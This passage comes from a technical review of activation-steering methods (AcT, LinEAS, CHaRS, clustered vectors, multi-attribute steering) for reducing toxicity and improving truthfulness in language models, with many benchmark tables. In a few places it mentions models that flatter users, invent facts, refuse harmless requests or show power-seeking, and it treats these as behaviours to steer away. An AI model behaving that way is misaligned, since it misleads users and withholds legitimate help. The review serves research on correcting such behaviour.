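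They also tested Mean-AcT, a version with no slope that subtracts r at every layer. Comparing the two versions shows how much matching the spread helps. The toxicity figures below are the shares of continuations that were toxic for 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its figures are the shares of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first.

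| Test and model | No steering | Shift only | Shift and rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

Rescaling made no measurable difference to toxicity, and the shift alone accounts for 81% and 96% of the improvement in truthfulness. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues show that toxic and non-toxic sentences have different spreads in Gemma, so equal spreads can't explain these results. The differences in spread probably have little effect on these behaviours.

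Both versions beat older steering methods, so the improvement must come from something they share, possibly the averaging over tokens. When the researchers fitted AcT to the last token instead, Gemma scored 48.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 51.9% when they averaged over tokens.

Rescaling did make the steering strength easier to set. In experiments that made Gemma write about a chosen concept, such as football, AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, the value the theory predicts. At that strength, typically 87% of sentences contained the concept. Mean-AcT worked best at about 2.5, which a user would have to find by trial and error.

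### Training the maps of all layers together

AcT fits each map without regard to its effect on later layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, argue that this makes the maps work less well on new inputs. Their method, LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), keeps one slope and one shift per coordinate but learns the maps of all layers at once. At each training step, it

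1. runs failing sentences through the model with the current maps in place,
2. sorts the resulting values of each coordinate at every layer, along with those of healthy sentences in the unedited model,
3. adds up the squared differences between values of the same rank,
4. adjusts every slope and shift to reduce this total.

The total is a distributional loss because it compares the two sets as wholes, without pairing individual healthy and failing sentences. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues fitted AcT and LinEAS to either 32 or 1,024 toxic comments and the same number of non-toxic ones. The table shows the share of toxic responses on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set of 2,546 prompts that provoke toxicity more often than those in RealToxicityPrompts.

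| Model | No steering | AcT, 32 | LinEAS, 32 | AcT, 1,024 | LinEAS, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.4% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.1% | 13.9% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18.6% | 11.1% | 12.1% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 25.2% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

With 32 sentences, LinEAS did better in three of the four models, though only in Gemma by a wide margin. With 1,024, it still had an advantage only in Gemma. Even there, it did worse than a simpler method, a fixed shift at each layer along a direction found by a linear classifier, which reduced toxicity to 2.7% and kept a slightly higher MMLU score. In the other three models, this simpler method did worse than both AcT and LinEAS at either sample size.

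The comparison with the difference-of-means vector is less informative. With 32 sentences, subtracting the vector at a single middle layer had almost no effect on toxicity in Gemma, and subtracting it at every layer reduced the MMLU score to about the level of guessing. In DeepSeek, subtracting it at every layer cut toxicity to 0.3% but raised perplexity above 1,000. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues don't count such results as successes, since random text isn't toxic either. But they ran the vector only at its default strength, and a lower strength might have avoided the damage.

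LinEAS depends less than AcT on the choice of layers. When both were applied to the outputs of DeepSeek's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, AcT raised toxicity from 18.6% to 24.3%, while LinEAS lowered it to 12.1%. Fitting LinEAS on 32 sentences took 564 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for AcT. Training LinEAS for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 reduced Qwen 7B's general abilities, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

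In Qwen 7B, a version of LinEAS with a penalty on every coordinate it changes could leave about 99% of the coordinates unchanged and still reduce toxicity as much as the full version. Perplexity and MMLU also improved. Reducing toxicity therefore doesn't require correcting most of the differences between the activations of toxic and non-toxic sentences.

### Giving some examples more weight

Dixon and colleagues repeated these experiments in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. With 1,024 pairs of examples, AcT raised the share of correct first choices on TruthfulQA by 4.7 percentage points in Gemma, close to its original result, and by 3.9 in Llama. LinEAS raised it by only 0.5 and 1.1 points. Both methods worked well against toxicity in Gemma. In Llama, AcT had little effect on toxicity as scored by a language model, while LinEAS cut toxicity by more than half.

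They then weighted the examples unequally, arguing that an average over a class mixes the intended concept with unrelated ones and depends heavily on a few tokens. They estimated each example's influence, which is how much extra training on it would raise the probability of completions that contain the concept relative to those that don't. The estimate favours examples that would do this with little change to the model's other predictions. Examples with more influence receive more weight when AcT or LinEAS compares the two distributions.

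| Method | Gemma, toxic outputs | Gemma, MMLU | Llama, toxic outputs | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.4% | 55.0% | 26.8% | 56.2% |
| AcT | 8.3% | 52.4% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| AcT, weighted | 3.1% | 43.8% | 17.7% | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 52.0% | 10.1% | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 55.4% |

Weighted AcT lowered toxicity but caused a large loss of ability, and its MMLU score in Llama came close to chance. Weighted LinEAS caused no such loss and removed 81% and 49% of the toxicity that plain LinEAS left. On RealToxicityPrompts and TET, the reduction was only 12 to 17% when scored by the same judge. The weights therefore seem to help, but much less on these standard prompts than in the table.

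For truthfulness, the benefit of weighting depended on the amount of data. With 32 pairs, weighting increased AcT's gain in correct first choices on TruthfulQA in both models, to more than unweighted AcT gained with 1,024 pairs. With 1,024 pairs, weighting made no difference to this gain in Gemma and reduced it in Llama. But weighting raised the average probability that the models gave to true answers at both sample sizes. Dixon and colleagues did not compare methods at equal capability, so some of the benefit of weighting, particularly for AcT, may come from steering harder.

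### Does a healthy distribution mean healthy behaviour?

All of these methods assume that a model will behave well if its activations resemble those from good examples. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found cases where this assumption fails. They computed difference-of-means vectors for single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some of these vectors separated texts with and without a concept very well, yet adding them made the model express the concept less. In Olmo, one such vector reliably detected short-sightedness but reduced it when added. These reversals held on average across inputs, unlike those Tan and colleagues observed on individual inputs.

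Moving the failing activations onto the healthy ones at such a head would make the failure worse. Matching the spread wouldn't help, because the average movement would still be −r. The problem can be detected in later heads, where Torop and colleagues found that activations moved as if the concept had become weaker. They used this to decide which vectors to reverse, without generating any text, and improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. LinEAS should be less prone to the problem than a map fitted at one layer, because its loss includes later layers, where the mismatch would grow.

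Another objection is that a transport map copies every difference between the failure and contrast sets, including accidental ones such as topic and length. A single vector also copies accidental differences, but only differences in averages. Suppose one coordinate reflects the length of a text, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the failure set, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 in the contrast set. The transport map, 4 + 3(x − 2), sends a state at 4 to 10, whereas the plain shift sends it to 6, so the transport map introduces the larger error.

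The error grows with distance from the failure mean, which is one reason to restrict the range in which AcT acts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), which uses nonlinear transport, similarly leaves states unchanged if they are unlike those it was fitted to. Neither safeguard removes the accidental difference from the map.

Matched pairs would remove much of this accidental difference. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted two versions of the same question, the topic cancelled out. In the toxicity experiments, the two sets are separate collections of comments, so nothing cancels. The published version of the method, *LinEAS*, presents unpaired data as an advantage, and such data is easier to collect. But the researcher then has to make sure that the sets are alike in everything except the behaviour. One way to check is to fit a map between two non-toxic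 sets that differ in length or topic as much as the original sets do. If that map also lowers toxicity, the accidental difference accounts for part of the original result.

The distributional loss also does not penalise changes to activations that need no correction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) combined LinEAS with a learned strength that could vary from input to input. When the strengths were trained on this loss alone, they were close to 1 for every input, so the method behaved like ordinary LinEAS. Preventing this required another term that directly penalises departures from the original activations.

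Matching two distributions can still leave individual states wrong. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the user's claim is true and −1 when it is false, and another is 1 when the model agrees and −1 when it disagrees. Half of the failures are agreements with false claims, at (−1, 1), and half are disagreements with true ones, at (1, −1). Healthy states are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each coordinate has the same mean and spread in both sets, so r is zero and AcT changes nothing. The full covariance matrices do differ, because the two coordinates are equal only in healthy states. But a failing state can reach a healthy group by changing either whether the model agrees or whether the claim counts as true. Both changes move it exactly 2 units, so the least-movement rule gives no reason to prefer changing whether the model agrees.

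## Do several local vectors beat one global vector?

A Gaussian transport map treats all failing states as one group. If they form several separate groups, a researcher can instead compute a vector for each group and add a weighted mix of these vectors to each hidden state, with the most weight on the vectors of nearby groups. In the earlier example with shifts of (2, 0) and (0, 2), two local vectors would repair both contexts if the failing states of each context lie in different regions.

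### One vector for each cluster of false answers

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, used several vectors because false answers are of many kinds. The questions in TruthfulQA alone fall into 38 categories, such as conspiracy theories, misquotations and logical falsehoods. For each question, the researchers took the mean activation of the truthful answers and subtracted that of the untruthful ones, at the last token and separately for each attention head. In a two-dimensional plot, the differences from related categories tended to lie close together. They then

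1. sorted these differences into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle,
2. trained a linear probe for each cluster at every head, to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers,
3. kept the 24 heads with the most accurate probes for each cluster,
4. used the weights of each probe as the steering vector for that cluster and head.

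When the model answers a new question, the activation a of a selected head becomes

a + α · Σ (1 − p_c(a)) v_c,

where the sum runs over the clusters, v_c is the vector of cluster c, and p_c(a) is the probability of truthfulness that the cluster's probe assigns to the activation. If one probe gives 0.2 and another 0.7, the head receives 0.8α times one vector plus 0.3α times the other. No step decides which cluster the question belongs to.

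The table shows results for LLaMA 7B. The open-ended score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Correction | Open-ended score | Multiple choice, correct answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| One vector, constant strength | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| One vector, adaptive strength | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Three clusters, constant strength | 40.4% | 28.6% |
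| Three clusters, adaptive strength | 42.3% | 28.8% |

Clustering accounts for most of the gain in open-ended answers, with a rise from 27.6% to 40.4% at constant strength. At that setting, the formula adds the same sum of vectors to a head for every question. If the experiment followed the formula, the rise came from a better constant correction and doesn't show that different questions need different vectors. Letting the strength vary with the input added only about 2 points, with or without clusters.

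The sum may work better because each cluster selects its own 24 heads, so the correction can act on more heads in total. Stronger steering is a less likely explanation, since the complete method changed the model's next-token probabilities slightly less than the single vector did.

The size of the improvement also depends on how it is measured. On multiple-choice questions, clustering added less than 1 percentage point at either kind of strength. An automatic judge rated 58.0% of the complete method's open-ended answers as truthful, while human experts rated 47.9% as truthful. Their rates for the unsteered model were nearly the same, at 24.0% and 23.4%.

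These tests used new TruthfulQA questions from the same categories of misconception as the fitting data. Without refitting, the method also raised accuracy by 1.9 points each on MMLU and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Wang and colleagues did not test the single vector on these two datasets, so the gains may not depend on clustering.

### Pairing clusters and mixing their displacements

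Adaptive Activation Steering needs truthful and untruthful answers to the same questions. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, developed a method called CHaRS that works with two unrelated collections of text and makes the correction depend on where a hidden state lies. It has five steps:

1. **Cluster both sets.** K-means splits the failure set into K clusters and the contrast set into another K. The size of a cluster is its share of its set.
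2. **Pair the clusters.** A transport plan specifies how much of each failing cluster goes to each healthy one. Each failing cluster sends out exactly its size, and each healthy cluster receives exactly its size. Among the plans that satisfy this, the method looks for short distances between cluster centres, with a bonus (the entropy term) for spreading a cluster over several destinations.
3. **Compute one displacement per cluster.** It runs from the centre of the failing cluster to the average of the healthy centres that the cluster goes to, weighted by the amounts in the plan.
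4. **Compute routing weights.** For a new hidden state x, each failing cluster gets a weight that grows with the cluster's size and falls with its distance from x. The weights add up to 1.
5. **Mix and add.** The push on x is the weighted sum of the displacements, and x moves by α times this push.

With K = 1, the push is −r for every state, as in ordinary steering. When the entropy bonus is small, the plan sends each failing cluster to only a few nearby healthy ones, while a large bonus spreads it across nearly all of them.

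In the underlying theory, each pair of clusters has its own affine map, which can rescale states as well as shift them. Abdullaev and colleagues dropped the rescaling because covariance estimates are noisy when clusters contain few examples. Giving each cluster its own variance for every coordinate did not improve results.

The toxicity test compared CHaRS with AcT, which shifts and rescales each coordinate separately. Both methods were applied at every layer, and a classifier measured toxicity in the continuations of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

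| Model | Toxic outputs: unsteered | AcT | CHaRS | Wikipedia perplexity: unsteered | AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% | 14.40 | 14.62 | 15.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% | 9.17 | 9.32 | 9.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% | 10.13 | 10.36 | 10.61 |

CHaRS left less toxicity than AcT in all three models, although in Gemma the difference was within the variation between runs. A language model used as a second judge gave the same ranking. But CHaRS also increased perplexity on Wikipedia text, by two to five times as much as AcT did, and in Gemma it lowered the MMLU score by 2.3 points, compared with 1.3 for AcT. Some of its advantage may therefore come from steering more strongly. The steered models' text was about equally natural with both methods.

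AcT also did worse here than in its original tests, where it left 13% of the unsteered toxicity in Gemma and 23% in Llama 3 8B. In this experiment, AcT left 23% and 40%, while CHaRS left 18% and 26%. The comparison with the original tests is rough because the prompts and fitting samples may differ, but it suggests that the AcT baseline was not performing at its best.

More importantly, the toxicity experiment had no plain-shift baseline. In the original AcT tests, shifting without rescaling reduced toxicity just as well as shifting with rescaling. Outperforming AcT therefore doesn't show that several local vectors beat one global vector applied in the same way.

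### The displacements always average to one vector

Makarov made the missing comparison and proved an identity that limits how a clustered map can differ from a single vector. Write pᵢ for the size of failing cluster i and Dᵢ for its displacement. Whatever the plan,

Σ pᵢDᵢ = (contrast mean) − (failure mean) = −r.

Each displacement is a destination minus a starting point. The starting points are the centres of the failing clusters, and their average, weighted by cluster size, is the failure mean. The destinations are averages of healthy centres. The plan gives each healthy cluster a total weight equal to its size, so the weighted average of the destinations is the contrast mean. The weighted average displacement is therefore the contrast mean minus the failure mean, and making the plan sharper or blurrier only changes how that total is divided among the clusters.

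Suppose that two failing clusters have sizes 0.75 and 0.25 and displacements (1, 0) and (−1, 4). Their average is

0.75 · (1, 0) + 0.25 · (−1, 4) = (0.5, 1),

which is the shift that ordinary steering would give every state. The clustered map gives a state something else only if its routing weights differ from the cluster sizes:

| Routing weights | Push |
|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | (0.5, 1) |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) |
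| 1 and 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0 and 1 | (−1, 4) |

In general, the push on a state differs from −r by Σ (wᵢ − pᵢ)Dᵢ, where wᵢ are the state's routing weights. If every state's weights are close to the cluster sizes, every state gets nearly the same push, −r, even if the clusters are real and their displacements are very different.

### How routing bandwidth limits the difference

In the released CHaRS code, the routing weight of cluster i is proportional to

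pᵢ · exp(−‖x − μᵢ‖² / (σ · h(x))),

where μᵢ is the cluster's centre and h(x) is the median squared distance from x to all the centres. The number σ is the bandwidth. It determines how quickly a cluster's influence falls with distance. Leaving aside cluster size, two clusters that are both within the median distance can differ in influence by a factor of at most e^(1/σ). At σ = 1, the value in the code, this is about 2.7. At σ = 0.1 it is about 22,000, enough to single out the nearest cluster. *IDEEA* (2026) avoids mixing altogether and selects one direction for each input, for example that of the nearest cluster.

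With the code's toxicity settings, the weights are even more uniform than this limit requires. The code clusters the averages of whole comments into four groups but steers individual tokens. The four centres lie close together and far from a typical token, so its distances to them hardly differ. Makarov found that, for a typical token, the largest distance-based weight was 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The average push differed from −r by less than 3% of its length.

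Adding clusters alone would have little effect on how much the push varies between tokens. Reducing σ from 10 to 0.1 multiplied this variation by 71 to 90. Changing the number of clusters or the sharpness of the plan over its whole range altered it by a factor of less than 4.

To see whether such small differences matter in generated text, Makarov steered Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B on 3,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The main test compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, the version of AcT that subtracts r at every layer. There were eight comparisons, one for each combination of two models, two strengths and two measures (toxicity and perplexity). The methods counted as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their relative difference lay entirely within 10% for toxicity or 2% for perplexity. All eight comparisons passed. This is stronger evidence of equivalence than finding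 no significant difference, which can also result from too little data.

When both methods acted at a single middle layer at strength 2, they produced identical text for about half of the prompts. In one exception, when the maps were fitted to the last token of each comment, CHaRS at its default settings left 34% less toxicity than the corresponding single vector in Granite at strength 3.

These results don't refute the advantage that Abdullaev and colleagues reported in the two larger models, because Makarov did not test those models. The steering also raised Gemma's perplexity by several times more than in published experiments, perhaps because those experiments measured perplexity on different text. But in the two models Makarov tested, steering with the default settings behaves like steering with one vector, as the identity implies.

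### A map that can treat tokens differently

Makarov then built a map designed to differ from a single vector. It used 32 clusters of individual tokens, a sharp plan and narrow routing with σ = 0.1. Even so, each token's most influential cluster received only about a third of the weight on average. The map acted at one middle layer, and the baseline was the difference of means fitted to the same tokens.

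At strength 3, this selective map left 37 to 39% less toxicity than the single vector in Gemma and 51 to 61% less in Granite. The ranges cover three random starts of the clustering. The single vector had itself removed 76 to 85% of the toxicity, so the remaining numbers are small. Of 3,000 continuations, the classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or more to

- about 465 in Gemma and 615 in Granite without steering,
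- 50 and 128 with one vector,
- 26 and 30 with the selective map.

The advantage was smaller at strength 2 and not significant at strength 1. At equal strength, the selective map also damaged the text somewhat more, with 17% higher perplexity in Granite at strength 3. It is fairer to compare the methods when they remove the same amount of toxicity. The single vector needed a strength of about 3.7 in Gemma and 4.4 in Granite to match the selective map at strength 3, and its text was then less natural than the selective map's.

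The result depends on the sharp plan. With the entropy bonus from the CHaRS code and no other change, the selective map reduced the output at strength 3 to repeated fragments. A likely reason is that a blurred plan sends every failing cluster to nearly the same place, the contrast mean. The displacement of cluster i is then approximately

−r − (μᵢ − failure mean).

The term in brackets is what distinguishes this cluster from the others, and narrow routing removes much of it from each token. For example, if a cluster consists of punctuation marks, the correction removes part of what makes a token a punctuation mark. Makarov suggests that this sideways push is the cause but did not test it.

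Counting repeated four-word sequences detected the damage, but perplexity did not. In Gemma, perplexity fell from 7.0 to 6.5 as the text got worse, because repeated short words are easy to predict.

### A nearly constant map does well too

Another map casts doubt on the explanation for why the selective map works. Makarov kept the same 32 clusters and sharp plan but used very wide routing (σ = 10) and left cluster size out of the weights. Each displacement then has a weight of about 1/32 for every token, so the push is nearly the same for all tokens.

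This push is constant but differs from −r, because small clusters now count as much as large ones. In the worked example, equal weights of 0.5 give (0, 2) instead of (0.5, 1). In the two models, the push's component in the intended direction was 4 to 10% longer than r, and its perpendicular component was about 15% of r's length.

The table compares both maps with the single vector. Negative numbers favour the map.

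| Map and strength | Toxicity at equal strength, Gemma | Granite | Perplexity at equal toxicity, Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, 2 | −16% | −29% | −3.4% | −7.2% |
| Nearly constant, 2 | −22% | −14% | −1.8% | −2.2% |
| Selective, 3 | −39% | −61% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| Nearly constant, 3 | −30% | −29% | −2.0% | −7.5% |

The nearly constant map thus left 14 to 30% less toxicity than the difference of means while treating all tokens almost alike. Part of this gain came from steering more strongly. At equal toxicity, the map's text was significantly more natural than that of the difference of means only in Granite at strength 3.

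The selective map might have succeeded for the same reason. Its average push on the test prompts also differed from −r, by 17 to 22% of r's length, so it changed both the average correction and the variation between tokens. Comparing it with the nearly constant map can't separate these effects, because the two maps differ in both bandwidth and the use of cluster size. The selective map left significantly less toxicity than the nearly constant one in Granite at strengths 2 and 3, but not in Gemma.

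A decisive control would be a single vector equal to the selective map's average push. If it worked as well as the full map, varying the push between tokens would be unnecessary, but if it did no better than −r, that variation would explain the gain. Makarov lists this control among the missing tests, along with tests of simpler ways to pair the clusters, such as sending each toxic cluster to the nearest non-toxic one. Without them, it is unclear whether optimal transport works better than another sensible pairing.

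The selective map moved function words and punctuation 11 to 17% less along −r than the single vector did, and words typical of toxic comments 1 to 6% more. It also gave each token its own push perpendicular to r, about 30 to 40% as long as r.

The clusters mainly grouped tokens by their role in a sentence. Most of the large clusters contained function words and other frequent words, while those with the longest displacements contained profanity and slurs. This did not match the original motivation for local vectors, which was that insults, threats and obscenity might need different corrections.

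The effect also varied across prompts. At strength 2, the selective map gave a toxicity score more than 0.05 lower than the single vector did on 5.9% of prompts in Gemma and 10.2% in Granite. It gave a score more than 0.05 higher on 4.5% of prompts in Gemma and 7.0% in Granite.

### The classifiers disagree about the size of the gain

All the toxicity figures from Makarov so far come from toxic-bert, a classifier trained on the same family of online comments that supplied the clusters, so the map may have learned to remove what this classifier detects. Two other classifiers provide a check, one trained on offensive tweets and the other on ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements that often contain no slurs or swear words. The table shows the change in mean score relative to the single vector at strength 3.

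| Classifier | Selective map, Gemma | Nearly constant map, Gemma | Selective map, Granite | Nearly constant map, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −39% | −30% | −61% | −29% |
| Offensive tweets | −9% | −8% | −18% | −8% |
| ToxiGen | −21% | −25% | −56% | −25% |

In Granite, both maps significantly beat the single vector under every classifier. In Gemma, the selective map's advantage was significant only at strength 3 under the offensive-language classifier, and it was not significant at strength 2 or 3 under ToxiGen. The two maps also scored similarly in Gemma under these two classifiers, so these results give little reason to prefer the map that treats tokens differently.

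Makarov suggests that much of the advantage may come from removing profanity and slurs. This would fit the contents of the clusters and would mean the map does less against politely worded hostile statements. No human readers judged the texts.

When scored with toxic-bert, the advantage over the single vector remained significant in 27 of 28 further comparisons, which covered other layers, other random starts, and models with weights compressed to 8 or 4 bits. The exception was an early layer of Gemma, where the advantage shrank to 1% at strength 3. Makarov chose the maps partly from pilot runs on the same 3,000 prompts as the final tests, which may have somewhat inflated the results. The study covers only models with about 2 billion parameters.

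### Where one average has less to offer

Toxicity is a hard test for local vectors because one global vector already removes most of it. Local vectors should have a larger advantage when individual corrections differ so much that their average is nearly useless.

A single global vector may work poorly in models that process images as well as text. *MAST* (2026) computed steering directions for five clusters of examples within each of four visual tasks. In tasks about distance and depth, the directions were nearly at right angles to one another. If five equally long vectors were at exact right angles, their average would have a cosine of only 0.45 with each of them.

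*Learning to Steer* (2025) tested the effect of such variation on a model that mentions objects absent from an image. Compared with no steering, the average steering vector increased these hallucinations about as much as a random baseline did. A method that predicts a separate vector for each input reduced them, probably because the objects a model might invent, and therefore the corrections, differ from image to image. This is better evidence than the toxicity results that a correction sometimes has to depend on the input, but the method learns to predict its vectors rather than mixing a fixed set of clusters.

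## Can several corrections be applied at once?

A model may flatter its users, invent facts and refuse harmless requests, and its developers will want to correct all three. If the correction vectors are at right angles to one another, the developers can add them together, because each moves the model's state along its own direction and not along the others. But vectors for related behaviours often overlap or conflict, and then each correction changes the effect of the others.

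### The geometry of a sum

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. At layer 14, the vectors for the casual and empathetic tones had a cosine similarity of 0.46, and those for the concise and expert tones had one of −0.45.

Let u₁ and u₂ be two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, and suppose that the state should move 1 unit along each. Adding one unit of both moves it 1 + c along each, since each vector contributes 1 along itself and c along the other. To get exactly 1, the coefficients a and b have to satisfy

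a + cb = 1 and ca + b = 1,

which gives a = b = 1 / (1 + c).

| Pair | Cosine | Movement along each vector, one unit of both | Coefficient needed | Total distance moved with that coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| Concise, expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.91 |

Simply adding the two corrections overshoots by almost half for the first pair and undershoots by almost half for the second. Solving for the coefficients fixes both errors, but the second pair then needs a large shift because its two corrections partly cancel.

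Reversing both vectors to remove both behaviours leaves their cosine unchanged. Reversing only one, to remove one behaviour and encourage the other, changes the sign of the cosine, so a pair that overshot before will now under-correct.

Real vectors also differ in length. Among the personality trait vectors that Ghasemi and colleagues studied, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. If we add equal multiples of the vectors, the longest dominates the sum.

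The coefficient of 0.68 is right only if later layers compute each behaviour from the state's component along the same vector that steers it, and the two vectors can differ. Suppose u₁ and u₂ each consist of a shared part and a part of their own, all at right angles. Compared with adding u₁ alone at full strength, adding 0.68 of both moves the state 1.37 times as far along the shared part, but only 0.68 times as far along u₁'s own part. Both behaviours therefore overshoot if they depend on the shared part, and fall short by a third if they depend on the separate parts, in which case plain addition would have been right. The movement along u₁ and u₂ is exactly 1 in both cases, so a researcher has to measure each behaviour with both corrections active.

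### Early failures and separate layers

The first systematic attempt to combine vectors had poor results. van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. Every vector except the one for sycophancy worked on its own. They then merged all five into a sum or mean, with or without weights, and added or subtracted the result. They called these eight variants "largely unsuccessful". Only short-sightedness still moved substantially in the intended direction, and opposition to immigration generally moved in the wrong one.

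Interference may not be the only reason. The mean of five vectors contains only a fifth of each, so it would have a weak effect even if they were all at right angles to one another.

Adding the five vectors at five different layers worked better than merging them. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking changed about as much as when each vector was used alone, though the effects on agreeableness and immigration were small and unstable. It isn't clear why using separate layers should help, since a vector added at layer 11 is normally still in the residual stream at layer 15. The comparison was also uneven, because van der Weij and colleagues tried many strengths for the separate layers but only fixed ones for the merged vectors.

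In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) tested separate layers on traits closer to real failures. One group had four traits, including power-seeking, and the other had three (evil, hallucination and sycophancy). For every token, their method assigns each trait the layer whose hidden states have recently become most aligned with that trait's vector, relative to the other traits. The method had the strongest effect in 21 of 28 combinations of trait, model and type of vector. In Llama 3.1 8B with difference-of-means vectors, one unit of steering strength raised the power-seeking score by 0.365 with this method, compared with 0.216 with fixed separate layers and 0.026 with the average of the four vectors.

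The average again contains only a quarter of each vector. SYNC also steers the prompt at every layer before the model starts to answer, so part of its advantage may come from steering more. SYNC was never the best of the three methods for sycophancy. The scores combine results from steering strengths that induce a trait and strengths that suppress it, so they don't show how well SYNC removes a trait.

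Vectors at nearly right angles can also combine poorly. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four models to answer briefly and in another language, adding each vector at a layer that suited it. The vectors were almost orthogonal, but on average steering worked less well than asking for both in the prompt. They attribute this to a slight overlap between the vectors at late layers, but they steered at earlier ones.

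### Orthogonalising the vectors

Making the vectors orthogonal corrects the movement along only one of them. The Gram–Schmidt method keeps u₁ and subtracts from u₂ its component along u₁. Adding the two results moves the state exactly 1 unit along u₁, but 1 + c − c² units along the original u₂. That is 1.25 units for the casual and empathetic pair and 0.35 for the concise and expert pair, and the second result is worse than with plain addition. The outcome also depends on which vector comes first.

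*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) compared this method with three others on pairs of writing styles. Every method weakened the styles by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with steering for one style at a time. With Gram–Schmidt, coherence averaged 37 out of 100 in Qwen2.5 7B and 56 in Llama 3.1 8B, well below the researchers' threshold of 75. Averaging the vectors after scaling each to length 1 kept coherence above 75. Part of the problem was that the researchers had tuned each vector to express its style as strongly as possible while the text stayed coherent, which left little room for a second vector.

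Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, treat all the vectors alike by changing the coordinates of the hidden state. The transformation has low rank, meaning that with k vectors it affects only k dimensions out of several thousand. It works as follows:

1. Split the state into a part made up of multiples of the steering vectors and a remainder at right angles to all of them.
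2. Write the first part as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂, and so on. The numbers z₁ and z₂ are the new coordinates, in which the steering vectors are perpendicular axes.
3. Rescale each coordinate so that the average example with the trait is at 1 and the average example without it is at −1.
4. Set the coordinates to the desired values.
5. Convert back and add the remainder.

Setting the values matters more than the change of coordinates. Raising z₁ by 1 and converting back adds u₁ to the state, so adding fixed amounts in the new coordinates is the same as plain addition. For a single vector, setting the value is the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues on a different scale. The result of applying several affine edits in turn depends on their order, because each one shifts the state along the earlier vectors. Setting all the coordinates together avoids this.

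Ogasawara and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking and coordination with other AIs. The table averages ten pairings with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87. Sensitivity is how much the first trait's score varies as the strength of the second changes, and range is how far steering can move the first trait's score.

| Method | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Range, second trait lowered | Range, second trait raised |
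|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting one value after the other | 0.36 or 0.98, depending on order | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting both in the new coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Interference fell by 45% compared with plain addition, and nearly all of the gain in range came from setting values. Interference also has sources other than the angle between the vectors. Wealth-seeking and short-sightedness have a cosine of only 0.03, yet the sensitivity of wealth-seeking was 0.57 with plain addition. Setting values reduced it to about 0.22, with or without orthogonalising.

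### When two behaviours share a cause

Ogasawara and colleagues also tried to make a model less sycophantic without making it colder.

| Correction | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Against sycophancy only | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Against sycophancy and for warmth, plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| The same, setting both in the new coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The last two rows compare the methods at matched effect, and the new method preserves more warmth. Orthogonalising may not be the reason, however. An additive version in the new coordinates reached 42.0%, although algebraically it should equal plain addition, so the methods must have differed in something else, such as step size. Even the best result left the model much less warm than before. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some examples showed both traits, and almost none of them were in the region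 for warmth without sycophancy.

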